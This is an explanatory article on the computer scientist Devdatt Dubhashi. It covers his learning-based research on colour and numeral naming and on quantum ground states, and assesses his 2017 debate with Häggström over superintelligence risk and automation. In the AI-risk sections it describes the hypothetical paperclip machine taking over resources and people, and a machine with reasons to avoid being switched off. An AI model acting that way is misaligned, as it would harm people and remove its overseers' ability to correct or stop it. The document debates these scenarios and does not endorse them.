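Efficiency was too weak a test, as Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) pointed out in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*. They generated hundreds of artificial colour systems at random around central colours. These were even more efficient than the human languages, but 38% of them did not closely resemble any human system.

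They solved this by adding generations. In each one, a new speaker first learns from 300 examples of the previous speaker's naming, and a new listener learns from the new speaker. The two then play the colour game and adjust to each other, and the speaker produces examples for the next generation.

Communication alone, as in the 2020 experiment, produced colour-naming systems more complex than human ones. When the systems were shaped only by learning across generations, they became too simple, and about 6% ended up with one word for all colours. Combining the two produced systems in the human range, even when 100 words were available. When the researchers started from efficient systems unlike any human language, the average distance to the nearest human system fell from 0.38 to 0.25. They could not say which features of the process were essential.

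### From "a few" to "ninety-nine"

Dubhashi next studied number words with Emil Carlsson and Fredrik Johansson in *Learning Approximate and Exact Numeral Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Some languages have only approximate terms such as "a few", some have exact words for a handful of small numbers, and others, like English, have rules for building a name for any number. In the paper, agents playing a similar game developed near-optimal systems of the first two kinds. The agents could send only one word at a time, so the third kind, recursive numerals, remained an open question.

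Recursive numerals need a different measure of efficiency because they are always exact. Milica Denić and Jakub Szymanik had proposed a trade-off between the number of basic number words and the average length of a numeral, giving more weight to small numbers because people use them more often. A language with separate words for every number up to 20 has short numerals, but its speakers have many words to memorize.

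In *Learning Efficient Recursive Numeral Systems via Reinforcement Learning*, Silvi, Thomas and colleagues (2024) gave the speaker a grammar that combines digits and multipliers by adding, subtracting and multiplying. For example, 43 is 4 × 10 + 3. The speaker encodes the shortest expression for a number from 1 to 50, and both agents earn a reward only if the listener gets the number exactly right. Occasionally, the program changes the grammar slightly, such as by adding a digit or removing a multiplier. It compares the old and new grammars for a while and keeps the one that earns more reward.

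After 100 such rounds, the grammars from eight poor starting points had moved close to the best possible trade-off, as human languages are. The grammars' vocabularies varied more in size than those of human languages, which tend to have about 10 to 15 basic number words.

The paper appeared in conference proceedings in 2025. That same year, in *Recursive numeral systems are highly regular and easy to process* (Prasertsom, Silvi and colleagues, 2025), Dubhashi and several of his co-authors challenged Denić and Szymanik's measure of efficiency, which the earlier paper had relied on. They pointed out that some very strange systems are just as efficient by that measure. In one of them, which resembles no known human language, 18 is 25 − 7, 19 is 25 − 6, 20 is 5 × 4 and 21 is 3 × 7.

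What is missing is regularity. Prasertsom and colleagues measured it by the number of bits it takes to describe the smallest machine that generates all the numerals from 1 to 99 and nothing else. Karo Batak, a language of Indonesia, needs only two rules, while English needs extra ones for eleven and twelve. They also measured how many bits of choice a speaker faces, on average, in producing a numeral. They compared 128 human languages with 10,000 random artificial systems, and none of the artificial ones was both more regular and easier to process than the human ones. (A few systems that others had designed to be efficient did beat the human languages, with digits and multipliers no larger than 5. They have very long names for large numbers, which hardly count in the average.)

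In *Evaluating the relationship between regularity and learnability in recursive numeral systems*, Silvi, Prasertsom and colleagues (2026) asked whether regular systems are common because they are easier to learn. They trained a single agent to recover numbers from numerals, showing it numbers about as often as people use them, so 1 and 2 made up three quarters of its training. Regularity made almost no difference when they tested the agent on the same mix, but when they tested it equally on every number from 1 to 99, it learned regular systems faster, presumably because it could reuse parts of small numerals in large ones.

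That is a reasonable test, since people do need to name numbers they have rarely heard. But the effect was weaker in a stricter comparison between variants with the same vocabulary and numeral lengths, appearing in 21 of 30 families. Other researchers found little sign of it in an experiment with English-speaking adults, though the participants learned only the numbers up to 20. The learning explanation is plausible for people, but so far the evidence comes from small neural networks.

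### Predicting quantum ground states

Dubhashi has also worked on a physics problem where the main question is how much data a learning method needs. The ground state of a quantum system is its state of lowest energy, and it largely determines the behaviour of many materials at room temperature. Physicists describe a system by its Hamiltonian, a formula for its energy with adjustable numbers such as the strength of the interaction between each pair of neighbouring particles. Calculating a ground state from the Hamiltonian alone is intractable in general, even for a quantum computer.

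*Predicting Ground State Properties* (Wanner, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) starts from examples instead. Each example pairs one setting of the adjustable numbers with a measured property of the resulting ground state, such as how strongly the spins of neighbouring particles are aligned. The task is to predict that property for new settings.

Sample complexity is the number of examples needed to reach a given average error. It grew as a power of the number of particles, n, in the first method with a proof, by Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues. Laura Lewis and others reduced it to the order of log n, so going from 20 particles to 400 only doubled it. In the 2024 paper it is "constant", meaning that it does not depend on n. It still rises steeply as the permitted error shrinks, and computing time still grows in proportion to n.

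This is possible because a local property depends mostly on the interactions nearby. Adding particles far away hardly affects it, so the program can learn a small function for each neighbourhood and add up the results. The proof therefore needs several assumptions:

- Each particle interacts only with others nearby, in a known layout, and each interaction depends on only a few of the adjustable numbers.
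- The system has a gap between its lowest energy and the next one for every setting, which rules out abrupt changes of phase.
- The property is a sum of local measurements.
- The new settings come from the same distribution as the training examples. The guarantee covers the average error, so individual predictions can still be bad.

The paper has two versions of the result. The first uses a form of linear regression and works for any distribution of settings, but the user must know in advance how the property breaks down into basic local measurements. The second uses a neural network and does not require that knowledge, but it needs a smooth distribution in which the settings of different interactions are independent, and a Hamiltonian that varies smoothly. It also assumes that training succeeds, meaning that the network fits the examples well and its weights stay below a limit that does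 not depend on n. Wanner and colleagues prove that a suitable network exists, but cannot guarantee that training will find it.

They tested the network on a model of a magnet with 20 to 45 particles and random interaction strengths. With 3,686 examples, its error was about half that of Lewis's earlier method and did not grow with the size of the system. Training also met the theorem's requirements. The examples came from simulations on ordinary computers, so the network has not yet been tested on noisy data from a real quantum experiment.

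### Bandits, companies and current work

Dubhashi has done a smaller amount of work on bandit problems, which are named after slot machines. In these problems, a program repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs and must balance trying new ones against using the best so far. The competition between grammars in the numeral game is a bandit problem with two options. Dubhashi has published on versions in which the options form clusters or a choice also reveals something about related options. In 2024 he and three colleagues published on active preference learning, where a program learns to rank a set of items by choosing which pairs to ask people to compare.

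Outside the university, he has been chief scientist at three AI companies: Machine Intelligence Sweden, Repli5 and Embedl, which makes neural networks small enough to run on devices with little computing power. Between 2018 and 2020, he co-wrote several papers on energy use that focused on LEGaTO, a set of tools for running programs efficiently on mixed hardware.

At Chalmers, he began a project called Learning Abstractions for Mathematics in 2026, with money from the Swedish Research Council.

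## How did he come to write on AI risk, and does his argument hold?

Dubhashi took up AI risk in response to other people's warnings. In January 2015, AI researchers and prominent figures in science and technology published an open letter calling for research on how AI affects society. Dubhashi and Lappin begin *AI Dangers* (2017) with this letter and complain that the media "grossly distorted and hyped" it into doomsday scenarios. Some coverage was milder. A photo caption in Lo's *Contemplating whether machine intelligence could render humankind redundant*, in the *South China Morning Post*, mentions the benefits of AI as well as the dangers.

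They also had two books to argue with, *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and *Here Be Dragons* (2016) by Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers. Bergström (2016), reviewing Häggström's book for a Swedish philosophy journal, explains that the dragons are existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. Häggström was interested in those that scientific progress might cause or help to prevent, and AI was one of several technologies he discussed.

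In May 2016, Dubhashi and Lappin, then a professor at the University of Gothenburg, gave a joint seminar called "AI dangers: imagined and real". The only known account of it comes from an opponent, Häggström. In a blog post the following February, Häggström (2017) recalled his surprise that they spent large parts of the seminar attacking his book and Bostrom's.

He also came away thinking they agreed on a good deal. All three believed that intelligence arises from physical processes, and that evolution is very unlikely to have reached the highest possible intelligence with the human brain, so they accepted that superintelligence was possible in principle. They disagreed about whether people could build it within a century or so.

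### The case against worrying about superintelligence

The article came out in February 2017, when most of Dubhashi's research was in machine learning. It first criticizes the idea of the singularity, the supposed point at which machines improve themselves so fast that they far exceed human ability. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested the idea in 1965. Later the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued for it by analogy with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

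Dubhashi and Lappin reply that Moore's law is about hardware and will eventually reach physical limits. Faster chips do not make programs smarter at the same rate, and they write that progress in AI comes in "irregular, and often unanticipated spurts". This is a fair objection to Kurzweil's analogy. But they also say that processing power and large amounts of data drove recent advances, so hardware mattered more to AI than their objection suggests.

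Those advances came from deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. Dubhashi and Lappin thought the jump from there to superintelligence "more than fanciful". Almost all the successes used supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples already labelled with the right answer, such as photographs labelled "cat", but most data has no labels. The programs also did narrow jobs like recognizing images, and none of them improved itself as Good had imagined. Dubhashi and Lappin cite a 2015 review in *Nature* by three leaders of deep learning, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who expected major progress to require complex reasoning as well.

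Dubhashi and Lappin call Bostrom and Häggström's argument, which does not rely on Moore's law, "more subtle". The argument uses a thought experiment about a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips. If the machine becomes capable enough, it may work out that it could make more by taking over all other resources, including people. Nobody has to give it a harmful goal for this to happen. (The article first refers to Häggström as "a mathematician" and cites the wrong reference, a book by the journalist John Markoff, but names Häggström later.)

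Dubhashi and Lappin objected that both books show "a striking lack of engagement" with existing technology, though they did not find a fault in the reasoning itself. The closest match they saw in existing technology was a reinforcement learning system that earns a reward for every paper clip. Such systems had learned to play Atari games and had beaten a champion at Go, but the two considered the technology primitive for more complex tasks. They also doubted that copying the human brain would work, because researchers had mapped essentially all the nerve connections of a nematode worm by 2006 and still understood little about its simple brain.

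Dubhashi and Lappin conclude that much, if not all, of the case for existential risk rests on "mere logical possibility". A superintelligent machine is logically possible, but so are many other threats. They argue that before responding to a threat, we need a decent estimate of the risk and some understanding of what would cause it. They think we have both for climate change and gene editing, but not for superintelligence.

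They go further, though, and call the probability of the singularity "exceedingly small, at least within the foreseeable future", while conceding in the same sentence that a meaningful estimate is difficult to compute. They add, without giving a source, that most researchers at the forefront of AI share their view. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* had already listed researchers who took the extreme risks seriously, starting with Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley. The list shows that the worry was not confined to outsiders, though it doesn't establish what most researchers thought.

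In their article, Dubhashi and Lappin praise safety research that grounds its concerns in real machine learning, and they give "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, as an example. One problem in that paper is a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because its reward takes no account of vases. The paper clip machine has the same defect on a vastly larger scale, since its reward leaves out nearly everything people care about. So the two sides agreed that a badly chosen goal can cause harm, and they disagreed mostly about how capable machines would soon become.

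### Who has to prove what?

In his blog post, Häggström accuses Dubhashi and Lappin of "vulgopopperianism", a word he made up from the name of the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper stressed that a single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, while no number of white swans can prove it. Häggström uses the word for finding a similar asymmetry in every dispute and always putting the burden of proof on the other side.

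Häggström sets out two hypotheses. H1 is that superintelligence is too hard for people to achieve by 2100, except by extreme luck. H2 is that it is within reach by then if progress continues unhampered. He thinks neither is obviously more plausible, so both need evidence. By his account, Dubhashi and Lappin took H1 for granted at the seminar and dismissed everything that supported H2. He says that when they discussed Kurzweil's proposal to scan a brain and run a copy on faster hardware, they mentioned one possible complication and treated the matter as closed.

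Someone with the opposite bias could argue that if superintelligence is out of reach, there must be some definite obstacle, and that until somebody proves this obstacle exists, we should assume superintelligence is coming. Häggström thinks this view is just as arbitrary as the one he attributes to his colleagues.

A Facebook exchange prompted him to write the post. A third person had asked Dubhashi whether even a small probability of H2 might deserve attention, since humanity's survival could be at stake. Dubhashi answered sarcastically that he and Lappin also ignored "the non-zero probability of a black hole appearing at CERN". CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and some people had feared that its new collider would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth.

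Häggström pointed out that the comparison was poor. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano had published strong arguments that the danger from the black hole scenario was tiny. For example, cosmic rays have been striking dense stars for billions of years with at least as much energy, and the stars are still there. Nobody had published anything comparable about superintelligence.

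Dubhashi then asked whether one must compute the probability of every crazy scenario before calling other things more pressing. Obviously not, but this defends ignoring a scenario that nobody has given reasons for, and Bostrom had written a book of reasons. Dubhashi also asked Häggström for evidence, which was a fair request. (These are Dubhashi's own words, but Häggström selected them.)

The argument continued below the post, where Häggström quoted a line from a longer Facebook reply by Dubhashi, who wrote that simplistic arguments about self-improving AI show "a total lack of understanding of where AI currently is". Häggström objected that these arguments concern what might happen after some future breakthrough. One commenter countered that if current methods have no bearing on the breakthrough, then recent progress in AI is no evidence that the breakthrough is near.

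### Dubhashi's answer

At a conference on digitalization in Gothenburg in June 2017, Häggström gave a keynote lecture, *Should apocalyptic AI scenarios be taken seriously?* (Häggström, 2017). Dubhashi presented a short paper there, *Singularities and Cognitive Computing* (Dubhashi, 2017), in which he answered the blog post directly.

He agreed that H1 and H2 are symmetrical, but only because both are too vague to have any meaningful probability. He read Häggström as giving each a 50% chance, though Häggström does not do so in the post. He also dismissed surveys on the question as "gutestimates", since the people answering have no meaningful evidence to weigh. If we must listen to such guesses, he wrote, an active AI researcher's should count for more than an armchair philosopher's.

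This position is more careful than the article's, but it undermines two of the article's claims. If H2 has no meaningful probability, its probability is not "exceedingly small" either. If opinions about superintelligence are gut feelings, the supposed agreement of most leading researchers is weak support for his view.

More usefully, he then asked what evidence for each hypothesis would look like. Evidence for H1 would be an argument that some fundamental limit stands in the way, and he knew of no convincing one. People had tried to derive such limits from computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory they need. Dubhashi, who had worked on complexity himself, did not believe these arguments. He wrote that similar reasoning would make self-driving cars impossible, because closely related problems are provably intractable, yet the cars had already driven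 thousands of miles.

He would judge H2 by progress in science and engineering and by what existing systems could do. He thought the state of the art in 2017 was very far from what H2 required. His argument therefore depended on the state of the art at the time, and because he knew of no permanent obstacle, rapid progress would weaken it.

### Jobs and the "wrong kind of AI"

Dubhashi and Lappin saw automation as the real danger. They wrote that up to 50% of jobs in countries like the United States and Sweden could disappear over the next few decades, and that accountants and medical and legal consultants were no longer safe. They attributed the 50% figure to "various reports". Dubhashi's conference paper cites a well-known one by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford, who put 47% of US employment at high risk of automation. Frey and Osborne were estimating how many jobs machines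 might be able to take over, not forecasting unemployment.

Dubhashi and Lappin argued that workers displaced by AI may have no safe sector to move to, because AI is a general-purpose technology and affects many parts of the economy at once. They took this argument from the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee and the writer Martin Ford. Dubhashi and Lappin used it to answer the usual objection that new technology creates jobs as well as destroying them, as when farm workers eventually found work in factories. They thought partnerships between people and machines, such as a doctor working with IBM's Watson system, might help, but did not expect them to be enough. They wanted governments to work with scientists and industry to plan for the disruption.

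In the conference paper, Dubhashi addressed another objection, known as Polanyi's paradox. People have many skills they can't put into words, so it seems nobody could program a computer to have them. He answered that machine learning doesn't need anyone to write down the rules, and concluded that "no task will be immune to automation".

This is hard to reconcile with his calm about superintelligence. AI research is also a task, and machines that could do it could help build better machines, which is Good's loop. Dubhashi could have replied that thousands of separate programs might take over all the jobs without any of them being generally intelligent, or that the last jobs would take centuries to disappear. He made neither argument, and he called the danger to jobs "real and imminent".

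He returned to the subject in December 2022 with *Can Universities Combat the 'Wrong Kind of AI'?* (Dubhashi, 2022), published in *Communications of the ACM*. The quoted phrase comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who object to AI that merely replaces workers when it could make them more productive. Dubhashi also saw an excessive focus on automation as the defining feature of the wrong kind of AI, and he expected automation to speed up after the COVID-19 pandemic. By now he wanted people to consider what was happening to the jobs that remained as well as how many were lost, and he thought universities should lead the effort to change course.

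The article came out within weeks of the release of ChatGPT, and it is his latest known public statement on the dangers of AI. Acemoglu was still speaking on the subject in June 2026, when he told Fortune (2026) that people should be talking about how AI displaces workers and increases inequality.

The job losses were slow to appear. The official US unemployment rate was about 4.7% at the start of 2017, just before the first article came out, and about 4% at the start of 2025.

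These figures do not refute a forecast about "the next few decades", since the first decade is not yet over. The unemployment rate also excludes people who have stopped looking for work, and it does not measure whether the remaining jobs have become worse. But in 2017 Dubhashi and Lappin described a trend that was already "increasing sharply", and eight years later it hardly showed in the unemployment rate.

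Even if Dubhashi and Lappin were right about jobs, it would not follow that superintelligence is harmless. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* makes this point against Acemoglu with a comparison to climate change, where today's hurricanes and wildfires are no reason to stop worrying about famine in 2100. The objection only partly applies to Dubhashi and Lappin, because they gave separate reasons for doubting superintelligence and used the threat to jobs mainly to argue about priorities.

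An argument about priorities assumes that attention to one danger takes attention away from the other. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) discusses two early studies that suggest otherwise. In one, present-day concerns about AI gained attention and resources in 2023, after heavy news coverage of existential risk. In the other, an experiment, people who first read about the extreme risks showed more support for dealing with the everyday ones. Häggström considers neither study conclusive.

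### Superintelligence by his own test

Dubhashi had said that evidence for H2 would come from the state of the art, which has since changed greatly. In 2017 he and Lappin wrote that progress in AI had not been exponential "in any meaningful sense". The research organization METR now measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, more than tripling each year, and had reached about an hour by March 2025. This is exponential progress in a meaningful sense, though the tasks mostly involve software and the trend may not hold for all kinds of work.

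The shortage of labelled data mattered much less than the article implied. Large language models get most of their training by predicting the next word in ordinary text, where the text itself supplies the right answer. In 2017 a reader, Myriam Abramson, predicted that new methods would reduce the need for labels and lead to software capable of self-improvement. She was writing to the magazine about a companion article, "Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity", by the computer scientist Alan Bundy. Bundy replied on the same letters page that it is all too easy to extrapolate from success in a narrow area to success in general. Abramson was right about the labels, although the method she named, generative adversarial learning, is not the one behind today's language models.

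The leading systems are also no longer narrow. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports on a *Nature* commentary in which four researchers in philosophy, computer science and linguistics argue that, by reasonable standards, artificial systems are already generally intelligent. People can dispute the standards, but a single model can now write programs, translate and discuss a legal case. Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026) describes a robot scientist that uses language models and automated reasoning to propose experiments on yeast, evaluate the results and refine its knowledge. The senior author, Ross King, is a professor of computer science in Dubhashi's department.

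It is less clear whether AI has started to improve itself. In the 2024 essay, Häggström treats the ability to do AI research as especially important, because progress might become orders of magnitude faster once machines match people at it. Language models already write code for the people who build the next models.

But that helps human researchers, whereas Good imagined machines that would design better machines by themselves. Dubhashi and Lappin's claim that the algorithms do not work in such a loop was accurate in 2017 but now needs at least some qualification.

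Their appeal to leading researchers is also weaker now. Hinton, one of the three authors they relied on for the limits of deep learning, has warned publicly since 2023 that machines may become much smarter than people and replace us. He called this a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, though he wanted those confronted urgently too (quoted in Häggström 2024). Bengio has also joined public warnings, while LeCun has long been a prominent sceptic. Russell, who was worried well before the article appeared, told AFP in February 2026 that the race between AI companies risks wiping out humanity (Forster 2026). These opinions are still "gutestimates" by Dubhashi's standard, but they come from the active researchers whose guesses he said should count for more.

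Häggström has had to revise his views too. In *Announcing "Crunch Time for Humanity"*, he says that the AI chapter of his 2016 book is now very much out of date. His 2024 essay explains that the best forecasts once compared trends in computing power with the human brain, but that forecasting now requires a close look at what the latest systems can do. Dubhashi had asked for much the same kind of evidence in 2017.

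To show that a superintelligent machine would be dangerous, Häggström also needs the premise that it may develop goals very different from ours unless we take great care. He argues that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and that almost any goal would give it reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. He admits that the premise is "not literally proven". Dubhashi and Lappin said little against it in 2017, because they thought such machines were too far off for the question to matter.
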